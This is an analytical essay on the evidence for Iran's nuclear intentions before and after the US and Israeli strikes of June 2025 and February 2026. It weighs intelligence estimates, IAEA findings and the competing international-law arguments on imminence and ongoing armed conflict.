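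Trump dismissed Gabbard's judgement that Khamenei had not ordered a weapon, saying "I don't care what she said" and that Iran had been very close to a bomb. Hours before the American strikes, Gabbard said that Iran could produce nuclear weapons "within weeks". That was a statement about capability, so it was consistent with her earlier judgement.

CIA director John Ratcliffe made a better argument for discounting the absence of an order. He told senators on 17 June that relying on this was like watching a football team march 99 yards to the one-yard line and saying the team did not intend to score. He was right that the lack of an order was little reassurance if Iran could act on one within days. An order is also easy to hide, because a leader can give it privately to a few people.

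But a football team gains nothing by stopping at the one-yard line, whereas a hedging state that stops short keeps its bargaining power and avoids some of the punishment that a bomb would bring. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% since April 2021, so it had been close to a bomb for four years without building one. Ratcliffe showed that Iran had a dangerous capability, but he assumed the intent he was trying to prove.

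Ariel Levite, a former Israeli security official, thought the argument was "hairsplitting". In his view, Iran was plainly trying to shorten the time it would need to assemble a weapon, and nobody could tell whether Khamenei had decided to build one or only to be able to build one sooner. That is probably the fairest reading of the evidence, but the distinction still matters, because a state that only wants the option might agree to stop.

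### Days, months or years

Officials also gave very different estimates of how soon Iran could have a bomb, partly because they were timing different things. Lillis and Cohen report in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* that an American assessment put Iran up to three years from being able to produce a weapon and deliver it to a target. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* compares the American timelines with a much shorter one from the Mossad.

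| Whose estimate | Time | What Iran would have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, May 2025 (Just Security) | Probably less than one week | Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb |
| Mossad (CSIS) | 15 days | A crude nuclear device |
| General Kurilla (Just Security) | Three weeks | Weapons-grade uranium for up to ten bombs |
| US intelligence (CSIS) | At least three months, after one to two weeks of enrichment | A deliverable weapon |
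| US intelligence (Lillis and Cohen) | Up to three years | A weapon and the means to deliver it to a chosen target |
| Netanyahu, in interviews (Shih and colleagues) | Months or a year | A weapon |

The two American estimates of the time to a deliverable weapon, three months and three years, are compatible only because the first is a minimum and the second a maximum. Such a wide range suggests that analysts knew much less about Iran's weapons engineering than about its uranium. American military commanders in the region leaned towards a shorter timeline than the civilian agencies. Austrian intelligence also differed from the civilian agencies, reporting in May that Iran's weapons development was "well advanced".

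Israel had good reason to care about a crude device. Even if the device was too big for a missile, Iran could test it in the desert and claim the protection that comes with being a nuclear power. But a government that fears a nuclear attack on its cities needs to know when Iran could deliver a weapon, and the Mossad's 15-day estimate does not cover that.

### The inspectors' finding

On 12 June, the day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar later cited the finding as part of Israel's case for war.

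The finding was serious, but most of it concerned the past. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), refers to three undeclared sites that had belonged to a nuclear programme Iran ran until the early 2000s. Iran kept material or contaminated equipment from that programme at one of them, Turquzabad, until 2018, then moved it to a place the inspectors could not identify. Iran also cleaned up sites and gave explanations that the agency found technically implausible.

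The board said the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. This meant that inspectors could not rule out a diversion, not that they had found one. The agency's detailed report of 31 May had found "no credible indications" of a current undeclared and structured nuclear programme, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* noted at the time.

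Grossi said the same after the war began. He told CNN on 17 June that the agency had no proof of "a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon". Three days later, according to Fox News' *IAEA chief on alarming state of Iran's nuclear program*, he said that Iran had enough material for several warheads but that he had no tangible proof of a programme or plan to make one.

His statements are stronger evidence about uranium than about weapon design. IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material, and they were unlikely to see a few physicists running computer models or testing explosives. They had also lost the wider access that Iran had given them under the additional protocol. The lack of proof is therefore only modest evidence against the Israeli dossier, though it leaves the claim about hidden material without independent support.

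The board's resolution also supported the talks between the United States and Iran and put off deciding when to report Iran to the Security Council. The board did not report Iran until September 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### What "point of no return" meant

According to The Economist, Israeli officials used "point of no return" to mean the moment after which Israel could no longer stop an Iranian dash for a bomb, although the phrase suggests a moment after which Iran could not turn back. That moment therefore depended on Israel's intelligence and air force as much as on Iran's scientists, and Iran could have reached it without deciding to build a bomb.

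An Israeli official asked Shih and colleagues what would happen if Iran broke out and Israel had no way to notice. The worry was reasonable. Suppose Iran needed six days to enrich enough uranium for a bomb and inspectors came every two weeks. Iran could start the day after a visit and move the enriched uranium before inspectors returned. Israel would then have to find a few dozen kilograms of uranium somewhere in a large country.

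The timing of Israel's decision suggests less urgency. Netanyahu issued a general order to prepare for a strike in the autumn of 2024, after Israel had weakened Iran's air defences. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Shih and colleagues that by March 2025 senior Israeli officials had decided to attack by June at the latest, with or without American help. One of them said this was because Iran would have rebuilt its air defences by the second half of the year. Netanyahu said after the attack that he had made the decision months earlier and chosen the exact date two weeks ahead.

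The reported decision came before Trump's talks with Iran began in April, the IAEA measured the stock in May, and the board made its finding, so none of these can have been a reason for it. Shih and colleagues conclude that the chance to hit a weakened enemy did more to drive the attack than new intelligence about a rush to build a weapon.

Israel could still have been right to attack. The evidence about the scientists dated from 2024, and a government may reasonably plan a war in March while hoping not to need it. Israeli officials insisted that they would not have attacked on opportunity alone. They were also worried about Iran's ballistic missiles, which they expected to increase from about 2,500 to 8,000 within two years. But Israel's deadline depended mostly on when Iran could defend itself again, whereas the deadline at Osirak in 1981 had at least depended on something about to happen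 to the reactor.

Fordow was a further problem for the idea of a point of no return. Israel had no bombs that could reach the plant's centrifuge halls, and in April Trump had refused Netanyahu's request for American ones. If the point of no return was when Israel could no longer destroy the programme alone, Iran had already passed it at Fordow. An attack that left Fordow intact might have given Iran both a reason to build a bomb and a place to make the material for it. Israel's plan made much more sense if the United States joined in, but Trump had not agreed to that when Israel struck.

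### The letters to the Security Council

The two governments gave their legal reasons after attacking. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, Danon (2025) forwarded a letter from Sa'ar describing "the existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Sa'ar said that diplomacy had failed and called the operation a measure of last resort in "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". He also mentioned an imminent threat of further missile and proxy attacks, and an "ongoing armed conflict".

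He did not mention Article 51 or expressly claim self-defence, as the legal scholar Adil Haque noted in Just Security. He did write that Israel was acting to defend its security and existence, so most lawyers have treated the letter as a claim of self-defence. Israel's representative Gilad Noam went further, telling the Security Council that Iran "intended to carry out" the threat, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces immediate threat, Operation Rising Lion was last resort*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Israeli assessment that Khamenei had not even ordered a weapon.

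*Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (United States Mission to the United Nations, 2025) cites Article 51. Dorothy Shea, who signed it, wrote that the United States had acted in collective self-defence of Israel and to protect its own interests, after exhausting peaceful measures. She described Israel's attack as the "latest stage" of an ongoing armed conflict with Iran. She did not say that Iran had decided to build a bomb, or that a nuclear attack was imminent.

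Shea based her argument about intent on Iran's past. She wrote that Iran's record of violence and its calls for the destruction of Israel left no basis for believing its claims of peaceful purposes, and that it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume Iran would not use a nuclear device. This put the burden of proof on Iran, much as American policy had put it on Iraq in 2002. Iran's record was a good reason to distrust it but could not show what it had decided in 2025.

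Iran replied in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) that Article 51 permits self-defence only if an armed attack occurs, and that the American strike on safeguarded facilities was an act of aggression.

### Had the last window come?

If imminence means that an attack is close in time, the case that Iran posed an imminent nuclear threat fails. Iran had no nuclear weapon, and Terry Gill, writing for the Lieber Institute, saw no open sign that it was preparing a nuclear attack on anyone. Sa'ar's claim about conventional missile attacks fits this reading better, but he gave no details of a planned attack, and *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Xu, 2025) finds no indication that Iran was preparing one in the days before 13 June. An imminent missile attack could have justified bombing launchers, but it would not explain why Israel bombed Natanz.

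Three days after the war began, Michael Schmitt, lead author of the Tallinn Manual, applied the last-window test to it in an article for the Lieber Institute. The test allows a state to act when its adversary intends to attack, has the capability to do so, and will soon be impossible to stop. The version Schmitt proposed in 2003 was strict about intent, requiring that the attack be almost certain and that the adversary have "irrevocably committed itself" to it.

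On the evidence available in June 2025, Iran does not appear to have met that standard. If Khamenei had not ordered a bomb, he could hardly have committed himself irrevocably to using one. Schmitt relied instead on Khamenei's repeated statements that Israel would disappear, including one in May that called it a "cancerous tumor". He argued that a state making such threats should bear the risk that others will misread it, and that Israel deserved more leeway because a mistake could destroy it.

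Israel had reason to take Iran's threats seriously, since Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at it in 2024. But Khamenei had been making similar threats for about 25 years, so they cannot show that anything changed in 2025. They are evidence of Iran's hostility, which nobody doubted, but they do not establish whether Iran would start a nuclear war that might destroy Iran as well.

Schmitt also had to loosen the capability requirement. He suggested that Iran might meet it by being likely to acquire a weapon in the near term, especially one it could then bury. Kevin Jon Heller objected strongly in *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025). In 2022 Schmitt had rejected Russia's excuse for invading Ukraine, using a version of the test that required an existing capability and a decision to attack. Heller asked how long "near-term" was, how likely the weapon had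 to be, and whether a country with poor bombs could strike earlier than one with good bombs. He thought a test that left these questions open would excuse honest mistakes about intent and encourage dishonest claims.

The Israeli case shows why Heller's questions are good ones. Estimates of when Iran could have a weapon ranged from 15 days to three years, and a lawyer could call any of them "near-term". Sa'ar's letter also referred to the last chance to prevent Iran from acquiring a weapon, whereas Schmitt's test concerns the last chance to prevent an attack. A state may acquire nuclear weapons and still be deterred from using them, as China was.

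Whether this was the last chance also depended on diplomacy. Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal, and Israel attacked on the 61st. But American and Iranian negotiators were due to hold a sixth round of talks on 15 June, and Trump had said shortly before the attack that an Israeli strike might "blow it". Israel's ambassador in Washington said Iran had no intention of giving up its programme, and Iran had responded to the IAEA board by announcing another enrichment plant in a secure location. These were reasons to doubt that the talks would work, but it is hard to call a strike a last resort while another government is still negotiating. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran desk in Israeli military intelligence research, thought Israel should have given the talks a chance.

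Schmitt concluded that lawyers could make a plausible case either way. Heller did not think the test was law. He counted at most four states that supported it (the United States, Britain, Australia and perhaps Israel), against the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which has repeatedly opposed widening Article 51.

Nicholas Tsagourias made the most confident case for Israel in *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025). He treated imminence as a judgement about all the circumstances, including how severe the attack would be, the chance of stopping it later, and the adversary's record. In his view, a state needs only a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an attack is imminent, and may have to keep some of the evidence secret.

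Tsagourias used Grossi's remark in April that Iran was "months, not years" from a weapon. Grossi was talking about Iran's capability, and had said in the same answer that it did not have a weapon. When the harm is nuclear, this approach requires very little evidence of intent. Samuel Berger's reason for bombing Al-Shifa had the same problem. One of the lists of factors Tsagourias quotes includes the risk of misjudging the danger, and after Iraq he should have given that risk more attention.

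The killing of the scientists raised the question of intent about individuals. Tsagourias argued that Israel could lawfully target civilian scientists who were making an irreplaceable contribution to a weapon, although guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross treats scientists' work as only indirect participation in fighting. His argument depends on whether the scientists were building a weapon. Nagel said they worked in academic settings, and Israel's own dossier described preparation for an order that had not come.

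### A war already under way

Another defence of the strikes does not depend on imminence. In an essay for the Israel Democracy Institute, Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany treated the strikes as an escalation within an existing war, so Israel needed no new justification for using force. Israel bombed a building at the Iranian consulate in Damascus in April 2024, Iran replied with missiles and drones, and the two exchanged fire again that October. Iran's allies had been attacking Israel since October 2023. In JUSTICE, Steven Zipperstein and Andrew Tucker argued that Israel was still defending itself in that war and so faced no deadline for its response.

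If they were right, Israel had to show only that a war existed and that the targets were military, not that Iran intended to build a bomb, let alone use one. The late Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, had even said that a state fighting in self-defence may continue until its enemy is no longer a serious military threat.

Israel had a better factual basis for this argument than in 1981, when its defenders pointed to a war that Iraq had never formally ended. Missiles had landed in Israel only months before the June 2025 attack. But Israel and Iran had not exchanged major direct strikes for more than seven months. Mary Ellen O'Connell, in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, defines armed conflict as an exchange of organised fighting and says no such exchange was under way when Israel attacked. Lawfare's *Rebutting the Case for Israel's June 2025 Strikes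 as Lawful Self-Defense* warns that allowing such long pauses within a single conflict would blur the difference between self-defence and preventive war.

Schmitt agreed that Israel and Iran had long been at war but rejected the conclusion. He thought a government must justify its use of force again when it greatly changes the nature of a conflict after a lull, and that attacking Iran's nuclear programme was such a change. This seems the better view, because without that requirement the argument would allow far too much, as it did at Osirak.

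*Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy*, published in Articles of War, points out that the legality of the American strikes depended on the legality of Israel's. A state can join in collective self-defence only if the state it is helping has that right. Iran was firing missiles at Israeli cities by 22 June, but if Israel had started the fighting unlawfully, Iran could claim that it was the one acting in self-defence. Schmitt thought the United States could lawfully help Israel stop missiles aimed at civilians either way. Bombing Fordow did not stop any missiles, and Shea described the strike as "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme".

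Most of the scholars in this debate considered the strikes unlawful. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer whose early analysis shaped much of the debate, called Israel's attack "almost certainly illegal", Middle East Eye reported. Gill also considered whether governments might excuse the strikes without accepting them as lawful, as they arguably did with Israel's raid on Syria in 2007. He thought this would require that a negotiated settlement had been virtually impossible and that the attackers had used no more force than they needed. He doubted that either was true of a campaign that killed much of Iran's military leadership while talks were still scheduled.

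## Iran, 2026: a second war and its effect on intent

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, during talks about its nuclear programme. The opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader. The American judgement that Iran was not building a bomb had rested largely on his refusal to order one. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Nine months later the IAEA does not know where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is. American officials think the new leader wants a warhead, but none has said publicly that he has ordered its construction.

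### What the first strikes had achieved

On 23 June 2025, the day after American bombers hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, the Defense Intelligence Agency issued its first damage estimate. It put the setback to Iran's nuclear programme at only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran's nuclear*, 2025). According to the estimate, the entrance to Fordow had collapsed but the underground halls had survived, most of Iran's centrifuges were intact, and Iran had moved some of its enriched uranium before the attack. The White House called the estimate "flat-out wrong".

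Analysts had produced the estimate within a day and with limited confidence, according to *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. The agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job, apparently because the estimate contradicted the president.

Vice President JD Vance made a better argument than the White House, saying that it did not matter if Iran still had its uranium because Iran could no longer enrich it to 90% or turn it into a weapon. This was reasonable as long as Iran had no hidden centrifuges. But Iran had been making centrifuges for four years without IAEA oversight, and Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association pointed out that a small secret plant could quickly enrich uranium from 60% to weapons grade.

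American agencies later estimated a longer delay. Before June 2025 they thought Iran could enrich the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months. After the strikes they raised this to nine months to a year, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The first estimate seems to have understated the damage, since the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running. Its figure of "a few months" for the delay was more accurate, since the later estimates imply a delay of about six months.

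The strikes would have delayed an Iranian bomb by about six months if Iran had started on one at once. As long as Iran did not start, the estimated time to build one would stay at nine months to a year.

### The loss of inspections

Because of the strikes, the IAEA also lost most of its knowledge of the programme. On the day Israel attacked, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the agency that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June because of the danger. Iran then suspended cooperation and barred inspectors from the bombed sites. In September 2025 it agreed with the agency to resume inspections, but it declared the agreement void after Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions (Israel National News, *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point*).

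By January 2026 inspectors had visited all 13 declared facilities that were not bombed, but none of the three main sites that were, according to *Standoff with Iran over inspections cannot go on forever, IAEA chief says* (Graham and Murphy, 2026). Iran had also failed to file a report on what had happened to the bombed sites and to an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs. The IAEA's guidance calls for inspectors to check such material every month, but they had not seen it for at least seven months.

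Lengthening the time Iran needs to build a bomb is less useful if other governments can't tell when it has started. Suppose that Iran had needed three months before the strikes, and that inspectors would have noticed missing uranium within two weeks. Other governments would then have had about ten weeks to respond. If Iran now needs nine months but can move the uranium unseen by inspectors, those governments may have more time than before or none at all, depending on whether their intelligence agencies notice. American and Israeli intelligence on Iran is very good, so they might well notice. But the United States and its allies used to have inspectors as well, and after June 2025 they depended much more on intelligence alone.

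### The claim of an imminent threat

President Trump said he had ordered the February attack because of an "imminent threat". He also said that Iran had been weeks away from a bomb, although his own agencies estimated nine months to a year. His claim is also hard to reconcile with Vance's argument the previous summer that Iran's uranium was harmless without working enrichment plants. By that reasoning, the uranium could have become an urgent danger only if Iran had rebuilt some of those plants.

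On 18 March Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in a written statement that the strikes of June 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that there had been "no efforts since then to try to rebuild their enrichment capability" (AFP, *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds*, 2026). In the same passage, she wrote that Iran had buried the entrances to the underground facilities and closed them with cement (Hall and Schneid, 2026).

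Gabbard left this passage out when she spoke. She instead told the senators that before the war Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure" and was still refusing inspectors access to key facilities (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that she also said Iran "maintained intention" to rebuild its enrichment programme. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why she had departed from her text. She answered that time had been running long, and he accused her of choosing to omit the parts that contradicted the president, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

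The written and spoken versions can both be true, since a country may try to recover in other ways while leaving its centrifuge halls in ruins. But a senator who only listened would have come away with the opposite impression from one who read the text. Gabbard confirmed the missing finding when Senator Jon Ossoff put it to her directly, as WDEF reports in *Gabbard confirms assessment that Iran's nuclear enrichment was "obliterated" in strikes*. In 2002, the public version of a secret American estimate lacked caveats that were in the original. In 2026, the spoken testimony left out an entire finding, but anyone could compare it with the written text within hours.

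Ossoff then asked whether the intelligence agencies had judged that a nuclear threat was imminent. Gabbard replied that only the president could determine "what is or is not an imminent threat", according to Common Dreams. ABC News reported that she stood by this before a House committee the next day. She had a point, because imminence is partly a legal and political judgement, but that judgement depends on facts her agencies are supposed to supply, such as whether Iran was weeks from a weapon. She declined to answer that question too.

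A senior aide to Gabbard had resigned the day before the Senate hearing. The aide said there had been no imminent threat, and that Israel and the media had misled Trump.

The finding in the written statement is strong evidence about the known plants, because satellite images can show whether anyone is digging out a tunnel entrance. It is weaker evidence about undiscovered plants, and it does not cover the surviving uranium. A defender of the war could reasonably worry that Iran was enriching uranium at a secret site, but nobody in the administration produced evidence that it was.

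The timing of the attack seems to have depended on Khamenei's whereabouts and had little to do with centrifuges. The CIA had worked out where he would be, and according to RUSI's commentary, this intelligence was decisive in the choice to strike at once. As in June 2025, the attackers struck when they did because an opportunity was about to pass. Weeks before the attack, the CIA had reportedly warned that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, might replace Khamenei. CIA director John Ratcliffe is said to have called the options for regime change "farcical".

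### A legal case that does not need imminence

D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, sorts officials' justifications for the war into protecting Iranian protesters, regime change and self-defence. The first had some basis, since Iran's government had killed thousands of people during protests in January. But the killings peaked a month before the strikes, and most states do not accept that humanitarian aims allow an attack without the Security Council's approval. Of the three, only self-defence is a settled legal ground for using force, and D'Alessandra thinks even a real and persistent threat does not justify it unless the threat is also imminent.

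On 21 April Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, published a memorandum in which he tried to avoid this requirement. ThePrint reported that the department put it on its website without sending it to the media. The text is in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026).

Rubinstein argues, much as some of Israel's defenders did in 2025, that a war was already under way. Iran and its allied militias attacked Americans well over a hundred times between 2021 and 2024, and Iran fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024. In Rubinstein's view, these attacks created an armed conflict that has continued "at the very least, since June 2025". A conflict ends only when the parties decide to stop fighting and do so, or when military operations have ended and the situation is stable enough that nobody reasonably expects them to resume. Both sides kept planning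 for more fighting after June 2025, so the conflict had only paused. A state in an ongoing conflict need not show again, before each new operation, that an attack is imminent or that force is necessary and proportionate.

He wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". Relying on such a theory would have been hard a month after Gabbard's testimony.

Rubinstein was probably right that the fighting might resume, and he made a good point that fewer states would stop to negotiate if they lost their right of self-defence by doing so. But if the conflict had never ended, Iran too could have claimed in January 2026 that it was free to resume fighting, and could have fired on American bases without showing any new necessity.

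The fullest rebuttal, in Just Security, begins with the administration's own statements that the war had ended. Trump announced its "Official END" in June 2025, and that October the State Department listed the war between Iran and Israel among eight he had ended. Rubinstein nevertheless wrote that no party had unilaterally declared hostilities over.

A more basic objection is that he confused two bodies of law. One determines when the Geneva Conventions protect soldiers and civilians, and the other determines when a state may use force in the first place. The first sets a very low threshold for "armed conflict", so that people are protected as early as possible. Capturing a single soldier can be enough to meet it, but meeting it does not give a state the right to attack. Just Security gives the example of Ukraine. Russia had already seized Crimea and part of the east when it invaded in February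 2022, so the two countries were in an armed conflict, but this did not make the invasion lawful.

To justify skipping the tests, Rubinstein relied mainly on a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, an earlier legal adviser. Egan had said that once a state has *lawfully* resorted to force against an armed group, it need not reassess imminence before each action against it. He did not mention necessity or proportionality, and a government paper from the same year said that both still apply during a conflict when force could affect other states' rights. Rubinstein extended Egan's rule from armed groups to states, and from imminence to the other tests.

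Even the start of the conflict is unclear. Rubinstein gave several dates, each qualified by "at least", which makes it hard to tell who attacked first. Both of Iran's barrages against Israel in 2024 followed Israeli attacks on Iranian officials or allies. If the conflict dates only from June 2025, it began with Israel's strike, which most of the scholars who examined it thought unlawful. A government could then attack unlawfully, wait, and cite the resulting conflict as its reason for attacking again.

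Rubinstein also argued that the operation would satisfy necessity and proportionality even if those requirements applied. This is hard to reconcile with the diplomacy, because Omani mediators had said shortly before the attack that technical talks would continue the following week. His theory also creates a problem under American law, which gives a president 60 days to withdraw forces from hostilities that Congress has not authorised. If the hostilities had been going on since June 2025, that period had ended long before February.

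### The footnote on nuclear weapons

Although Rubinstein disclaimed imminence, he wrote that any assessment of it should account for the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the adversary's conduct, and the chance of stopping the threat later. In a footnote he went further, arguing that the right of self-defence could not "rationally" require a state to wait until a hostile enemy had a nuclear missile ready to launch. He wrote that the last effective opportunity to defend civilians would be "before it obtains a nuclear weapon and the ability to attack with it".

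Rubinstein's footnote goes further than most versions of the last-window argument made in 2025. Michael Schmitt's test at least required that the adversary intend to attack, while the footnote requires only that it be "self-avowedly hostile", and applies to Iran "or other rogue regime". The footnote also sets no earliest point for a strike before the state obtains a weapon, so it would cover one a week or ten years before the first bomb.

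The footnote is persuasive where a state has decided to use a nuclear weapon and is about to finish it, since waiting for the launch would be absurd. But Rubinstein assumes that a hostile state with a bomb will use it, and that only an earlier attack could prevent this. American officials considered that assumption about China in 1964 and rejected it. In the main text he was more careful, writing that Iran's programme would pose an immediate danger to Israel "if it led to the production of a nuclear weapon", a possibility his agencies had been trying to assess for 20 years.

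Because of the disclaimer, the United States has not formally adopted the footnote as its reason for this war, but another government could still quote it. More than 100 international law experts had by then signed a letter, listed in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*, warning that the strikes violated the UN Charter. Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury/Operation Roaring Lion* collects articles on both sides. Some commentators more sympathetic to the war wrote of a tension between law and survival when a state faces an existential threat, which is different from saying that the law allowed the war.

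### No further delay

By May, after two months of war and an early-April truce, American agencies still thought Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, Reuters reported. The second war had not changed that estimate. The United States had aimed mainly at Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry. Israel hit some nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in March, but few that aircraft could easily destroy were left after June 2025. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thought the uranium was probably in underground sites too deep for American bombs. The IAEA believed that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan, and American officials had considered sending ground troops to get it.

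The unchanged figure is some evidence that Iran had not rushed to build a bomb. If it had started in the summer of 2025, it should have been most of the way there by May, and the agencies evidently did not think it was.

The estimate may also miss part of the effect. David Albright argued that Israel's killing of scientists had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work, because "know-how certainly can be destroyed" even if knowledge cannot. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran could no longer defend its nuclear sites if it rushed for a weapon. Both effects are plausible, but the number of months does not reflect them, and Iran can rebuild air defences and train physicists. The war also did harm. By late November, 23 American service members had died, and Iran had choked traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

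In June, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, according to The Free Press Journal's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*. Rafael Grossi, the head of the agency, said of the inspections, "This is going to happen." The day before, Iran's foreign ministry had denied that inspectors would visit the bombed sites. By late July, each side was accusing the other of breaking the agreement.

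### Pickaxe Mountain

Attention then moved to a tunnel complex about two kilometres south of Natanz, which Americans call Pickaxe Mountain. Iran began building it in 2020, after someone sabotaged a centrifuge workshop, and told the IAEA it would put sensitive work inside a mountain to protect it. Inspectors have never been inside. Israel believes that Iran has stored part of its enriched uranium and some advanced centrifuges there, according to *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026).

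In September Grossi said that satellite images showed "some indications that there is movement" around Pickaxe Mountain, but that the IAEA had no concrete information about activity inside. Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran's fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026) reports this alongside Trump's warning to Iran that week not to "get cute". Analysts studying satellite images have found more road traffic there this year than ever before, but could neither confirm nor rule out the presence of centrifuges, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026). Iran says that no nuclear work takes place there and has not answered the agency's requests for access.

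Trucks outside a mountain tunnel, and the reported transfer of centrifuges into it, are poor evidence of Iran's intent. Iran would move centrifuges there if it planned to enrich uranium for a bomb, but also if it only wanted to protect them from the next air raid, which is how some American officials interpreted the transfers. The United States and Israel had given Iran a good reason to use a plant closed to inspectors by bombing the ones they could enter.

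In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran accused Western governments of using the agency to prepare for military action, and pointed out that Israel had attacked one day after the board's finding in June 2025. When Grossi addressed the Council on 27 October, Russia and China voted against discussing the subject. Grossi said the agency had seen no sign of work to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, dpa-AFX reports in *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), but added that satellites could not replace inspectors.

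In 2025 inspectors could still visit the facilities that had not been attacked, but in the autumn of 2026 they could enter only the Bushehr power station. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the agency said in its November report that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. In January Grossi had warned that he might one day have to say, "I don't have any idea where this material is". On 18 November he told reporters in Vienna that the agency could not say where the material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*.

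Iran now says inspectors cannot return until the war has permanently ended. A deputy foreign minister suggested the agency probably wanted to see the damaged plants to judge how well American weapons had worked. The United States has offered $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. Grossi replied that inspectors were the best source of that information.

### Did the war change Iran's intent, or only its leader?

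In July, American officials told the *New York Times* that, according to a new assessment, Mojtaba Khamenei was far more interested in nuclear weapons than his father had been. They said he saw little value in a crude device too big for a missile and wanted a warhead small enough to fit on a long-range one. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) adds the officials' caveat that much of the intelligence dated from before the war.

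That caveat matters a great deal because the agencies were judging Mojtaba's present intentions from what he had said before the war, when he was the leader's son and had no power to act on it. The strike that killed his father also wounded him, and he had not appeared in public in the five months between then and the assessment. He may want a bomb more since the attack, or he may fear that building one would get him killed, and the assessment does not establish which. It also appeared as Trump was meeting his advisers about escalating the war, and the *Times* noted that it could help to justify escalation.

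If the assessment is right, Mojtaba was already interested in a weapon before the war, and the war gave him the authority to order one. His father had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons and, on the American account, had held back from ordering one for more than 20 years. Gabbard's 2025 judgement, the most important finding about Iran's intent, concerned a decision by his father alone, and it lapsed when the attackers killed him. In her written statement of March 2026, quoted in The New American's *Gabbard Roasted in Senate Hearing, Written Testimony Contradicts Trump*, Gabbard said that the agencies were watching for how "the current or any new leadership" would approach a weapons programme.

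Separate evidence suggests that opinion in the wider government has hardened. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the 88 clerics who appoint and oversee the supreme leader, called reviewing Iran's military doctrine and considering leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty an "unavoidable necessity", citing repeated American threats. ABC Color's *Importante cuerpo político y religioso iraní pide revisión de la doctrina nuclear* (2026) reports that calls to leave the treaty and build a weapon had multiplied in the preceding weeks. TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that on 23 November a senior member of parliament said withdrawal bills were already drafted and parliament would pass one quickly once the state decided.

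These statements were made after the attacks and refer to them, so they are better evidence that the war itself changed minds than the July assessment is. But they are public statements by a government that is negotiating through Qatar and Pakistan, and a threat to leave the treaty is one of its few remaining bargaining tools. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's National Security Council, said in early November that there was no decision to change nuclear doctrine, as Naharnet reports in *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). Mojtaba had also approved the June memorandum, which included a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, though he said he disagreed with it in principle.

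The physical evidence is also ambiguous. Iran has left its bombed plants in ruins, which may mean that it has given up enrichment for now, or equally that it knows satellites would detect any rebuilding there. Iraq also left Osirak in ruins after 1981, while it built a much larger programme in secret. In mid-October Israeli and American security officials did not see a "ticking bomb" that required immediate action, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *לקראת תקיפה?*.

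The war has probably made Iran more likely to decide to build a bomb, mainly by changing who would make that decision and by discrediting those who had argued for restraint. Iran does not appear to have decided to build one yet. Both judgements deserve less confidence than the American assessments of early 2025, when inspectors were still measuring Iran's uranium and Ali Khamenei's views were well known.

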